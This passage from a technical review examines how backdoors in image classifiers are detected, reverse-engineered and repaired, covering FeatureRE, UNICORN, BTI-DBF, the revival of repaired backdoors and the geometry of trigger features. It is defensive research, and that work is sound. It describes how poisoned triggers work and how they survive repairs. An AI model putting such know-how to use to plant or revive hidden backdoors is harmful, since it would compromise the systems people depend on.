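It is less clear how the scheduler works in FeatureRE. Shen and colleagues designed it for small pixel triggers and excluded filters from its scope. It measures progress by the size of a pixel mask, and FeatureRE has no pixel mask. Wang and colleagues write only that they use the scheduler to select the most promising labels, without defining "promising" for a feature mask. The scheduler can also cause the search to miss a backdoor, because time may run out before the search has finished optimizing for the true target label.

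### Separating planted backdoors from natural ones

Even a perfect search will raise false alarms, because clean networks have weaknesses that look like backdoors. One such weakness is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that pushes most pictures towards one label. Another is a "natural trigger" between similar classes, made of ordinary features of the target class. *EX-RAY*, a 2021 paper, gives an example from a clean ImageNet model, in which a 25 × 25 pixel patch resembling a junco's eye and beak makes the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

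FeatureRE screens its results with the method from *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which checks whether a trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of that paper, describes the procedure.

It begins with clean pictures of the source and target classes, say hummingbirds and juncos, and looks for the smallest mask M₁ such that swapping the marked features between the two sets swaps their labels. It then does the same for clean hummingbirds and hummingbirds with the candidate trigger, which gives a second mask M₂. (In both masks, 1 marks a feature to swap.) The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

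Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Because the search for masks is partly random, two masks can differ and still do the same job. Liu and colleagues therefore also test whether each mask works in place of the other, and treat the trigger as natural if every swap succeeds more than 80% of the time. If all the triggers found in a model are natural, the model counts as clean.

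The swap has to work in both directions. Suppressing hummingbird features can turn a hummingbird into a junco without adding any junco features, and a search in one direction can miss this. In one clean model, the two one-way masks shared only one entry, while the two-way masks shared many.

The filter removes many false alarms, but it also discards real backdoors. Liu and colleagues added it to ABS, an older scanner that looks for suspicious neurons, and tested it on models from the second round of TrojAI. For colour-filter triggers, false alarms among 552 clean models fell from 293 to 32, but correct detections among 276 backdoored models also fell, from 260 to 204. Across all their main tests, the filter removed 78–100% of the false alarms but caused up to 30% of the backdoors to be missed.

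FeatureRE may also miss backdoors because, as the previous section described, a planted trigger can move a picture's last-layer features close to the clean average of the target class. M₁ and M₂ might then overlap for a real backdoor, and the filter would dismiss it. The similarity term in the code also makes such a backdoor harder to find, since it steers F away from those features. Both the filter and the similarity term treat resemblance to the target class as evidence against a backdoor, and this evidence becomes less reliable the more completely a network merges triggered pictures with that class.

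### Repairing the network by flipping units

Once it has a mask, FeatureRE can also try to disable the backdoor. Wang and colleagues do this with neuron flipping, an idea they took from AI-Lancet, an earlier method for locating the neurons behind a network's errors. Flipping reverses the sign of each masked unit and leaves the others alone:

Flip(a)_i = −a_i if the mask marks unit i, and a_i otherwise.

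The repaired classifier, B(Flip(A(x))), needs no retraining and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The code uses the fractional mask directly and multiplies each unit's value by 1 − 2m_i, so a mask entry of 1 flips the value's sign, an entry of 0.5 sets it to zero, and an entry of 0.05 shrinks it by a tenth.

In the ResNet-18 code, the features passed to this head during training were never below zero, so a unit flipped to a negative value is outside the range the head was trained on. The effect is still easy to work out because the head is linear. If a unit used to add some amount to the target's score, it now subtracts the same amount. The effect is harder to predict when a head has further non-linear layers.

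In the toy network, a trigger that sets s = 4 adds 8 to the score gap. Setting s to zero would remove the 8 and leave the decision to c1 and c2, as on a clean picture. Flipping s subtracts another 8, giving

g = c2 − c1 − 11.

The content features only range from 0 to 4, so the network can no longer choose the target class. This stops the attack, but the network now also assigns triggered pictures that really show an aeroplane to the other class. The usual attack success rate excludes such pictures, so it would not reflect this error.

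In the favourable case, the masked units are active only when the trigger is present, so s is zero on clean pictures and reversing its sign changes nothing. If the mask also marks units that respond to ordinary content, reversing their sign distorts the scores of clean pictures twice as much as setting those units to zero would.

Flipping does not help when the trigger works by zeroing a unit that normally counts as evidence against the target. Such a unit is constant on triggered pictures, so it meets FeatureRE's definition of a backdoor unit and the search may well mark it. But flipping leaves a zero unchanged on triggered pictures, and on clean pictures it turns evidence against the target into evidence for it.

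## How is a feature-space trigger turned back into an image?

FeatureRE's mask and pattern describe what a trigger does inside the network, but looking at the trigger or trying it on a photograph requires an image. Running the feature extractor backwards from the pattern won't produce one, because many images share the same masked features and most feature vectors don't come from any image.

### Why the extractor has no inverse

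A feature-space trigger may not determine a single image. For example, an extractor might take a picture with two pixels, p and q, each between 0 and 1, and output two features, a₁ = p + q and a₂ = p. If the mask marks only a₁ and the pattern sets it to 1, the pictures (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all match equally well.

The same extractor also shows the opposite problem, a feature vector that no picture can produce. A white picture, with p = q = 1, has a₁ = 2. Splicing that value into the features of a black picture gives (2, 0), but a₁ reaches 2 only when p is 1, and then a₂ is 1 as well. The head still returns a label for (2, 0).

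Real networks have both problems on a larger scale. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, while the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 outputs 8,192 features. The features of all possible pictures therefore form a set of at most 3,072 dimensions in an 8,192-dimensional space, and almost certainly no picture will produce a vector chosen at random from that space. The features of pictures that look like photographs cover much less of the space.

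At FeatureRE's default limit, a mask of zeros and ones fixes up to about 410 features, which gives up to about 410 equations in 3,072 unknown pixel values. If one image satisfies these equations, it usually belongs to a family of solutions with at least 2,662 dimensions.

### What the generator and its limits contribute

FeatureRE runs the extractor forwards on images from the trigger generator F and never inverts it, so every value that goes into the pattern t comes from an image. The average of those values may not match any single image, but the limit on their spread keeps it close to values that images do produce.

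The limit on image change narrows the many possible solutions to those close to the original image. It is based on an assumption about attackers, who usually want their triggers to go unnoticed, rather than on any property of the network. A conspicuous trigger could therefore exceed the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE with different limits, using 20 CIFAR-10 models with IAD backdoors and 20 clean ones. Raising the limit on image change from 0.05 to 0.35 increased the number of backdoored models detected from 18 to 20, but false alarms rose from none to three. Raising the limit on spread from 0.10 to 0.50 increased detections from 17 to 19 and false alarms from one to two. These increases are as expected, since looser limits make a solution easier to find in any network, backdoored or not. However, differences of one to three models are too small to show which limit matters more.

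### A flagged model may have no working image trigger

To decide whether to flag a pair of labels, FeatureRE measures how often the head accepts the spliced features:

Pr[ B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ t) = y_t ].

Someone who wanted to use F's pictures as triggers would care about a different number:

Pr[ B(A(F(x))) = y_t ].

The first can be high while the second is zero. In the toy network of the earlier sections, the target class wins when

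g = c2 − c1 + 2s − 3

is positive. Take two clean pictures with features (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and suppose the mask marks s alone. Suppose also that F raises s to 2.6 in both pictures, but damages them in a way that raises c1 to 4. The splice takes only s from F's pictures, so the score gaps are 0.2 and 1.2, and both spliced vectors get the target label. F's actual pictures have the features (4, 1, 2.6). Their gap is −0.8, so neither of them gets it. FeatureRE would report a success rate of 100% for a generator that never works.

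In the published objective, only the limit on image change discourages this damage, because the unmasked features of F's pictures never enter the loss. Conversely, if F raised s only to 2 but lowered c1 to 1, its pictures would work but the splice would fail on both clean pictures. The warm-up in the published code partly addresses the problem, but the main search then goes back to splices, and F can drift.

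The defender could close the gap with little extra computation by running F's pictures through the whole network and reporting that success rate next to the spliced one. The test should use clean pictures that the search has not seen, since a U-Net can easily overfit to ten pictures per class. It should also include some clean networks, because a flexible generator may find small changes that fool those too. The defender could also add the whole-network loss to the objective, so that the search favours pictures that work.

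Xu and colleagues ran this kind of check when they compared BTI-DBF, which isolates the benign features first, with five earlier methods. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target labels and ran every method five times on each model. They then fed the generated images to the backdoored network and took the most common output as the method's prediction of the target label. FeatureRE's prediction was correct in 82% of trials for BadNets, 92% for Blend and 88% for the clean-label attack, but only 18% for WaNet, 22% for IAD and 16% for BppAttack. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

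Those last figures seem inconsistent with FeatureRE's own tests, which flagged nearly all the WaNet and IAD models. One possible explanation is that the splices work but the pictures don't. Another is that FeatureRE, which trains a separate generator for each candidate label, may have settled on a generator for the wrong label whose pictures worked well enough. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the success rate of the generator for the true target.

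### UNICORN: a mask and pattern in another space

UNICORN requires the picture itself to work. It also gives the image change a definite form:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t).

Here φ is a reversible function that maps the image to another space, m and t are a mask and pattern in that space, and φ⁻¹ maps the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to Neural Cleanse's.

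A ripple like the one in the SIG attack needs a mask over nearly the whole picture when the mask is applied to pixels, but φ can make that mask much smaller. For example, φ can be the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The ripple is one of those waves, so a mask over a few entries is enough to set its strength.

The defender doesn't know which space the attacker used, so UNICORN learns one. It trains two U-Nets, P in place of φ and Q in place of φ⁻¹, and searches over P, Q, m and t to minimise

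loss(f(x'), y_t), with x' = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t),

where f is the whole classifier. The search has to respect four constraints:

- Q(P(x)) must lie within 0.01 of x, so that a picture without the trigger comes back almost unchanged.
- The mask m may cover at most 10% of the transformed space.
- The structural similarity between x' and x, a measure of how alike two pictures look, must exceed 0.85, where 1 means identical.
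- The trigger's features must work with the content of another picture.

The last of these carries over the idea behind FeatureRE. UNICORN takes the values of the units in its feature mask, m_f, from the triggered picture and the values of all other units from a different clean picture z, and requires that

loss(B(m_f ⊙ A(x') + (1 − m_f) ⊙ A(z)), y_t) < 0.5.

A cross-entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target label, so the requirement is fairly mild. It is an extra constraint on an image that must already fool the classifier, whereas in FeatureRE the splice determines the verdict.

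In the UNICORN paper, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this constraint on CIFAR-10 models with eight kinds of backdoor. The recovered triggers worked on an average of 94% of whole pictures not used in the search with the constraint, and about 65% without it. The constraint probably helps because the search uses only ten clean pictures per class. Removing it should make the target label easier to reach, but P and Q can then reach that label through changes that suit those pictures and few others. A trigger whose features work with any content is more likely to work on new pictures.

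The constraint helped little when the formula could not express the trigger. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse and tested the combination on a filter backdoor, the recovered trigger's success rate rose only from 64% to 70%.

UNICORN's flexibility makes its results harder to interpret. Because P and Q are learned, the mask and pattern can't be interpreted without them, and a different pair of networks could represent the same image change with a different mask. The 10% limit is also weaker than it would be for pixels, since Q can spread one masked entry over the whole image. The similarity constraint probably does more to keep the trigger small. The search takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

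### How closely do recovered triggers match real ones?

FeatureRE's evidence on this is visual. Its appendix shows clean, triggered and generated versions of nine images, along with their features, for ResNet-18 models with filter, Blend and SIG backdoors. The generated features resemble the real trigger's. Nine examples with no reported distance between the features show that a match can happen, but not how often it does.

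In the UNICORN comparisons, the trigger recovered for an attack that put a yellow patch in the upper right corner was also yellow and in that corner. For the filter, WaNet and BppAttack backdoors, Wang and colleagues recovered changes that covered the whole image, as the real triggers do. They acknowledge that the recovered and real triggers may still differ.

The cosine similarity between the features that real and recovered triggers produced was 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for a filter and 0.69 for BppAttack. On the same network architecture, the recovered BppAttack trigger worked on 96% of unseen pictures and the WaNet one on 86%, even though the BppAttack trigger's features matched less closely.

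Xu and colleagues instead measured the distance between the features of pictures with the recovered trigger and those of pictures with the real one. For CIFAR-10, the table below gives this distance and then the share of trials in which the method found the right target label.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.20; 100% | 22.52; 82% | 18.34; 100% | 7.81; 100% |
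| Blend | 6.49; 100% | 33.10; 92% | 2.19; 96% | 1.79; 100% |
| WaNet | 0.41; 16% | 0.85; 18% | 0.50; 86% | 0.15; 100% |
| IAD | 0.09; 18% | 0.13; 22% | 0.09; 18% | 0.03; 100% |
| Clean-label | 0.09; 100% | 0.24; 88% | 0.37; 100% | 0.09; 100% |
| BppAttack | 11.75; 16% | 11.79; 16% | 12.38; 34% | 6.38; 98% |

BTI-DBF has the smallest distance, or ties for it, in every row. Its developers ran these tests themselves and gave every method 5% of the training images (2,500), whereas FeatureRE and UNICORN normally use 100.

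The distances are hard to compare across rows. FeatureRE's distance of 0.13 for IAD looks far better than its 22.52 for BadNets, yet FeatureRE found the right label much more often for BadNets. This may be partly because the scale of a network's features is arbitrary. It would help to know how far the real trigger moves the features, because if an IAD trigger moves them by only 0.13, a generator that left the image unchanged would also score 0.13.

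Scale cannot explain every mismatch between distance and label accuracy. When Xu and colleagues tested the methods against IAD on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, UNICORN had a smaller distance than BTI-DBF, 0.27 against 0.29, but it found the right label in 32% of trials, while BTI-DBF found it in all of them. Xu and colleagues noticed that small distances could occur with wrong labels and left the explanation to future work.

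The toy network suggests that distance in feature space can be a misleading measure of whether a recovered trigger works, because the head responds more strongly to some directions than to others. If the real trigger gives a picture the features (3, 1, 4), a recovered trigger that gives (3, 1, 2.4) is 1.6 away but fails, with a score gap of −0.2. Another that gives (3, 4, 4) is 3 away but succeeds, with a gap of 6.

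### Other image changes that reach the same backdoor

Even a perfect match in the features would not identify the picture the attacker used. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) used only a poisoned network and some test pictures to construct several new patches that worked as well as the attacker's or better. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, which suggests that the patches depended on the backdoor. Their method covers only patch triggers and relies on a person to choose promising regions, and they acknowledge that their expertise may have influenced the results.

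If a trigger works by shifting the features along the backdoor direction r, and the head outputs the target label once the shift is large enough, whatever the picture shows, then very many image changes other than the attacker's trigger must also work. A small image change d shifts the features by about Jd, where J is the matrix of gradients of the features with respect to the pixels. The shift along r is then a single number, r · Jd. Requiring this number to reach a certain size places one condition on 3,072 pixel values, so d can still vary in 3,071 dimensions.

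The argument assumes that the extractor is nearly linear, which is reasonable for small changes but doubtful for a large patch. It also doesn't show whether the alternatives are faint, or whether they disturb other features enough to spoil the effect.

Experiments from March 2026 tested the idea with BadNets, Blend, WaNet and IAD backdoors in two kinds of network. One experiment moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures step by step along the backdoor direction of a BadNets model. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to nearly 100% by the time the shift matched the one the real trigger causes. A search then found image changes that push the features in that direction. With these changes, 92–100% of CIFAR-10 pictures received the target label. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the figure ranged from 63% to 99%.

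These changes are triggers only in a loose sense, because the search tailors each one to a single picture. Most ordinary networks are also vulnerable to tailored changes, so a high success rate doesn't prove that a change uses the backdoor. Movement of the features along the backdoor direction is better evidence, but it is still ambiguous, because an ordinary search for the target label that didn't use the backdoor direction had similar success and moved the features in a similar way. The backdoor region may be so large that any search ends up there, or the backdoor direction may largely coincide with the direction of the target class itself. The second explanation would fit the earlier evidence that networks move the features of triggered pictures towards that class's average.

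The results after repair are more troubling for defenders, because new tailored changes still worked on most pictures. One repair method, BAN, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons with adversarial noise. On CIFAR-10 it cut the original triggers' ASR to 9–21%, but the tailored changes still succeeded on 74–87% of pictures. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the network to imitate the internal responses of a clean one, cut the original triggers' ASR to 8–10% but left the tailored changes at 63–85%. Retraining on correctly labeled pictures that carried the original trigger had much the same outcome, except that it did not fully remove the original trigger for IAD.

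Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, had already found that repaired networks keep much of the backdoor's internal response. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered pictures in a clean, a backdoored and a repaired network. They then scored the repaired network on a scale from 0 (like the clean network) to 1 (like the backdoored one). Many repaired networks scored high even though their ASR was close to zero.

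Zhu and colleagues also revived the backdoor by slightly adjusting the original trigger. They used the same adjustment for every picture, which is stronger evidence that the backdoor survived than changes tailored to each picture would be. But because the adjustment starts from the attacker's trigger, the result shows only that similar triggers still work, not that very different pictures do. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in three other defences on a German traffic-sign dataset. With the paper's own defence, the revived triggers had an attack success rate below 50% in only half of the scenarios.

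### What a recovered picture identifies

If a recovered change works when the defender runs new pictures through the whole network, the defender knows that a change of that size leads to a particular label. That may be all that matters for deciding whether to deploy the network, since anyone who finds the change can exploit it.

A recovered patch that works doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. The clean network that mistook hummingbirds for juncos also had a working patch, so the defender still needs to compare the suspect network with clean models or filter out natural triggers. The attacker's trigger may also look different from the recovered one. A filter that searched incoming photographs for the recovered patch could then miss the real trigger, and an investigator trying to trace the backdoor to its author might be working from the wrong picture.

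The difference matters most for repair. Training the network to ignore one recovered change can leave many others working, as the experiments with the original triggers show. The feature mask may be the more useful half of FeatureRE's output for repair. If very different images all activate the backdoor through the same few units, disabling those units would block all of them, including triggers that no search has found.

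## Do backdoored networks really have this geometry?

Disabling a few units can block every trigger only if the backdoor depends on just a few units. Researchers have looked for this structure by plotting features, splitting networks at different layers, deleting a single direction from a network's weights, and analyzing the problem mathematically. No single study tests all five of the earlier assumptions (few units, near-constant values, independence from content, alignment with units, and one target), and some results support one assumption but count against another.

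### FeatureRE's feature plots

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six attacks: BadNets, the clean-label attack, the filter attack, WaNet, SIG and IAD. They plotted the last convolutional layer's features for clean and triggered pictures on three axes. The first two axes are the directions in which the features of the clean training pictures vary most (their first two principal components).

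The third axis represents the backdoor. To build it, they ran pictures with the real trigger through each network and applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each unit contributes to an output. The 3% of units that mattered most to the backdoor became a mask m, and each picture's height in the plot was

z = ‖m ⊙ A(x)‖,

the length of the vector of masked activations. Most triggered pictures had similar heights and so formed a flat sheet, while the clean pictures did not.

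The real trigger determined the third axis, so a gap between clean and triggered points was bound to appear, because units that drive the backdoor must respond differently when the trigger is present. The similar heights of the triggered points are more informative, since the selection doesn't force them. The plots can't show whether a defender without the trigger would find the same units.

Even the similar heights are weaker evidence than they look. The length combines all the masked units into one number, so very different patterns can have the same length. With two masked units, (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5) all have length 5. Having more units makes this worse, because their variations average out. In a layer of 8,192 features, 3% is about 246 units. If each of them varied independently and evenly between 0 and 2, the length would average about 18, with a standard deviation of only 0.5.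 The sheet would look flat even though no unit was close to constant. Real units do not vary independently, so this is an extreme case, but it would have been better to plot the spread of each unit.

The plots therefore give some support to the few-units assumption, because a small group of units responds by a similar total amount to a patch, a filter, a warp and a pattern that differs from picture to picture. The plots don't show that the other 97% of units are unnecessary. Neural Cleanse gives better evidence of that with an experiment in which the top 1% of neurons kept the backdoor working on their own, but it covered only patch triggers. The plots also don't test whether values are near-constant, and they can't test alignment with units because SHAP was already ranking units.

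### Does the separation persist in later layers?

Wang and colleagues also ran FeatureRE with the network split at five different layers. The table shows the share of ResNet-18 models that the method correctly classified as clean or backdoored.

| Attack | 9th layer | 11th | 13th | 15th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Filter | 88% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
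| WaNet | 85% | 88% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| IAD | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Average | 86.5% | 87.75% | 89.5% | 94% | 94.75% |

The rising averages fit Wang and colleagues' claim that independence, once present, persists in later layers, but they are a weak test of it. Each attack had 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, so a single model changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The dips for the filter attack and WaNet are one model each, and the total rise from the ninth layer to the last is about 13 verdicts out of 160. A proper test would follow individual models and check whether FeatureRE ever found a backdoor at the 11th layer but missed it at the 13th.

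The comparison between layers is also uneven. Earlier layers of a ResNet-18 have more features, so the 5% limit on the mask allows more units there. The limit on spread depends on the scale of the activations, which can vary by layer. Lower accuracy at the ninth layer could mean that trigger and content still overlap there, or that the default limits suit the last layer better.

Wang and colleagues support the claim with a network that they deliberately trained to mix trigger and content. Its benign accuracy was 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for an ordinary BadNets model. This way of mixing them lowered accuracy, but other ways may lower it less, and the rotated toy network had mixed units without losing any accuracy.

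More direct evidence on individual layers comes from research on cleaning training data. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and WaNet, poisoning 10% of the pictures. They used three versions of each attack: all-to-one, all-to-all, and untargeted, in which each poisoned picture gets a random label. They then plotted the features of 2,000 training pictures at various layers with t-SNE, a technique that flattens many dimensions into two while trying to keep neighbouring points together. They used their knowledge of the real trigger only to colour the points, not to compute the axes.

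No single layer separated poisoned from clean pictures in every attack. With all-to-all BadNets, the two groups were distinct in shallow and middle layers, such as the sixth and tenth, but the separation faded in deeper ones. The groups were also distinct in the shallow and middle layers with untargeted BadNets. With all-to-all WaNet, there was no clear separation in most layers.

We would expect this fading if deeper layers group pictures by label. In an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, triggered frogs go to the next class, "horse". Once a layer has combined "frog" and "trigger" into "horse", later layers don't need to represent the trigger separately, and the triggered frogs can end up among the clean horses. The claim that separation persists therefore looks doubtful for all-to-all attacks. In an all-to-one attack, triggered pictures from every class go to the same label, so the network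 has less need to combine the trigger with the content.

The t-SNE plots do not refute FeatureRE's geometry, though. t-SNE uses distances over all the features, and a few hundred constant units could have little effect on those distances if the thousands of others vary with content. A tight cluster would not confirm the geometry either, since triggered pictures can be close together without having the same value on any particular unit.

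Hou and colleagues also report results relevant to independence from content. In the all-to-one attacks, ASR approached 100% within the first ten epochs of training. It stayed below benign accuracy in the all-to-all attacks and was close to zero in the untargeted ones. They also mapped which parts of a picture influenced the prediction. For all-to-one BadNets, the influential region was small and lay around the trigger. In the other cases it moved to the rest of the picture and was larger than for the corresponding clean picture. These results fit the earlier point that an all-to-all backdoor has to use the content, but the experiments don't test whether each pair of classes has its own constant pattern, which FeatureRE's search over pairs would need.

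Hou and colleagues built their detector around the variation between layers. From each channel of each hidden layer, it takes the activation that is most unusual for that layer. It combines these values into one description of the picture and looks for a compact cluster. If differences between ordinary classes split the clean pictures into groups, it drops the last few layers, including the one that FeatureRE uses by default. But the method starts with a training set that contains thousands of triggered pictures, so someone who has only the finished network can't search for clusters this way.

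### Deleting one direction from a vision transformer

Plots show which features accompany a backdoor, but not whether the backdoor depends on them. Testing that requires changing the features and seeing what happens to the label. Karayalçin and colleagues did this in March 2026 with vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. Their main results cover 33 networks in which the attack had an ASR of at least 90%.

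They used the known trigger to compute the backdoor direction r, the average change it causes in the features, at each layer. They then added r to the features of clean pictures. A vision transformer has a vector for each image patch, called a token, and a class token that collects information for the final prediction. Adding r to all tokens changed the prediction to the target label for 93.7% of clean pictures on average, while adding it to the class token alone did so for 67.6%. Subtracting r was less effective. Subtracting it from all tokens restored the true label for 53.8% of triggered pictures, compared with 2.1% before.

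In a second experiment they removed the direction from the network's weights. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running set of features called the residual stream. The researchers picked the layer where adding and subtracting r had the largest jump in effect, scaled that layer's direction to length 1 (written r̂), and replaced every table of weights W that writes to the stream with

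W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W.

The replacement sets the part of each output along r̂ to zero for every picture and keeps the rest. For example, if r̂ is (0, 0.71, 0.71), an output of (1, 4, 2) becomes (1, 1, −1).

Mean ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The networks gave 64.7% of triggered pictures their true label, and distortion from the trigger may explain some of the remaining errors. ASR fell below 5% for every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of the 6.7%. In one of those Blend models, ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%.

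This is good evidence that the backdoors depend on a single direction in the features. The addition experiment also supports independence from content, because the same vector works on pictures of many classes. It is weaker evidence for near-constant values, because adding the average shift can activate the backdoor even if the real trigger shifts each picture by a different amount.

As with convolutional networks, the direction could belong to the target class rather than to the trigger. Appendix results from Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that this is partly true. They include recall (the share of a class's clean pictures that the network recognises) for a single class, evidently the target. In CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, deleting the direction cut this recall from 89% to 74% for ISSBA and from 73% to 38% for BppAttack. For TrojanNN, another patch attack, deletion blocked the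 backdoor but also cut recall from 90% to zero. Such losses barely change overall accuracy, because the target is only one class in a hundred.

Another of their experiments suggests that the two directions are not always the same. They altered clean images without the trigger, using PGD, a standard method for finding small image changes that cause errors. For the images that ended up in the target class, they measured the cosine similarity between the change in the class token and the backdoor direction. In CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning, the average similarity at the seventh layer was 0.84 for BppAttack but only 0.08 for BadNets, and the BadNets figure was still only 0.29 at the 11th layer. The PGD changes reached the target class without moving far along the BadNets direction, so in that network the backdoor direction can't simply be the general direction toward the target class.

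### Units, directions and the type of trigger

FeatureRE's mask selects units, while the transformer experiments concern a direction that may involve all of them. Karayalçin and colleagues object to searching for backdoor neurons in transformers because the parts of the network read from and write to the residual stream through linear operations. If the stream's axes were rotated and the weights adjusted to match, the network would compute the same thing, apart from the normalisation steps, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. A transformer may also represent more features than the stream has dimensions, in which case the features can't each have their own coordinate.

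Despite this objection, FeatureRE's masks may still be right for a ResNet-18, whose non-linear function treats each unit separately. Karayalçin and colleagues did not compare a mask over units with a direction in the same transformer, so how much worse the mask would do is unknown. Their results support the idea that the backdoor is low-dimensional, but not that it aligns with units.

They also found that static and distributed triggers behave differently from layer to layer. For BadNets, Blend and TrojanNN, which use the same pattern in the same place every time, adding r across all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. There the network has not yet combined information from different patches, so r consists of many local changes, each tied to one position. The Blend trigger, for instance, covers the whole picture with a faint cartoon, and each patch contains a different piece of it.

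For IAD, WaNet and BppAttack, the pixel changes depend on the picture. A fixed vector in the early layers did not reach the real trigger's ASR, which suggests that the pictures don't yet share a response there. A shared response appears in later layers. Adding r to the class token has almost no effect in the early layers, but its success then rises sharply over two or three layers. The rise comes earlier for WaNet, ISSBA and BppAttack than for static triggers. With ISSBA, it begins around the fifth or sixth of 12 layers, and this hardly changes with the dataset or the amount of poisoning. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that such triggers leave small traces in every patch, which the network can detect in each token separately, whereas a static pattern requires it to check particular positions.

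This fits FeatureRE's premise that very different pixels can produce similar features, at least in the later layers. It also means that the near-constant assumption can hold for one trigger but not another at the same layer. A patch produces consistent local features almost from the first layer, while a warp may produce consistent features only deeper in the network, after earlier layers have summarised its effect.

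### Near-linear neurons

Four of the five researchers behind FeatureRE proposed a mathematical explanation in the same year. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) considers a trigger that overwrites a fixed set of pixels with a fixed pattern. It states a theorem that if the attack always succeeds and no other trigger works, the triggered pictures correspond to exactly one "hyperplane" on which the network outputs the target label.

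The flat shape comes from the trigger, not the network. If a 3 × 3 patch fixes 27 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, all patched pictures lie in a flat set of 3,045 dimensions, even before anyone trains a network. The theorem is about pixels and doesn't imply that a warp or filter produces a flat set among hidden features. Its second condition is also hard to meet, because researchers have repeatedly found other image changes that activate the same backdoor.

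In the same paper, Wang and colleagues compared hidden units in a clean ResNet-18 and a backdoored one. The trigger pushed the backdoor neurons' inputs into the positive range, which didn't happen in the clean network, or in the backdoored network without the trigger. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a unit whose input stays positive behaves like a linear one. However, the researchers had planted the backdoor with a method that confines it to chosen neurons, so the experiment can't support the few-units assumption.

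A unit can also behave almost linearly without having nearly constant values. If its input ranges from 1 to 100 on triggered pictures, it stays on the linear side of the ReLU, which passes the variation on unchanged. The ReLU produces a constant output for negative inputs, which all become zero.

The researchers turned their theory into a training method called NONE, which looks for neurons that are active on almost all inputs, removes training pictures with unusual activations, and resets the suspect neurons before training continues. Across their tests of planted backdoors, average ASR fell from 93.34% to 1.91%. They credit this to the removal of linearity, but removing the poisoned pictures might well be enough to prevent the backdoor by itself. In one ResNet-18 test with BadNets, NONE found 99.92% of them. The method also became less effective as the patch grew, with ASR after training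 rising from 1.07% for a 3 × 3 patch to 32.27% for 15 × 15 and 99.82% for 20 × 20. Wang and colleagues think this happens because large triggers are easy to learn. Large triggers might also affect more neurons, which would go against the few-units assumption, but the experiment did not measure this.

### Why a network learns a trigger so easily

A theory from September 2026 studies how a trigger feature arises during training. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that is simple enough to solve exactly:

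f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The sign of f decides between two classes. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is β/2 times the square of the input's component along a direction u, so it responds strongly to unusually large values. Each class is a cloud of points, and both clouds have the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts them by a fixed amount α in a trigger direction v, and gives them the other label.

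Without poisoned data, training sets β to zero. With poisoned data, β grows in proportion to πA², where A is the size of the trigger relative to the normal variation in its direction. A triggered input also has a squared value of about A², so the total push towards the target label grows as πA⁴. For a purely linear neuron, it grows only as πA². If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the linear neuron needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same ASR, while the quadratic neuron needs one about 3.2 times as strong. When π is small, the loss of clean accuracy is tiny, of order π².

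Seddik and Seddik checked these predictions mostly on synthetic points drawn from distributions fitted to image datasets. They also trained a real neural network, both with its internal features fixed and with them free to adapt. At every level of poisoning, a weaker trigger was enough when the features could adapt.

Several assumptions limit what this implies for FeatureRE. The main results treat the trigger as unrelated to the difference between the classes, so the theory partly assumes independence from content. They also fix u in advance as the direction that best detects the trigger and assume unlimited training data. With only two classes, there can be only one target. The trigger is a constant shift, which resembles the ripple of SIG more than a patch or a warp. A model with one neuron can't show that a large network would keep the trigger in a small share of its units, or that the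 trigger's direction would line up with them.

The theory supports the idea that a network can learn a specific direction for detecting a trigger, but not the idea that triggered inputs have near-constant values along it. In this model, the trigger moves inputs along the direction u without reducing how much they vary. If A is 4, clean inputs average 0 along u and triggered inputs average 4, but both have a standard deviation of 1. A boundary can separate the two groups fairly well, but the triggered points don't collapse onto a flat set like H.

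The input's content also still affects the prediction. When the two classes are far enough apart for 93% clean accuracy, ASR levels off at about 98.5% for small π, however strong the trigger is. The remaining triggered inputs are still classified correctly because they contain enough evidence for their true class.

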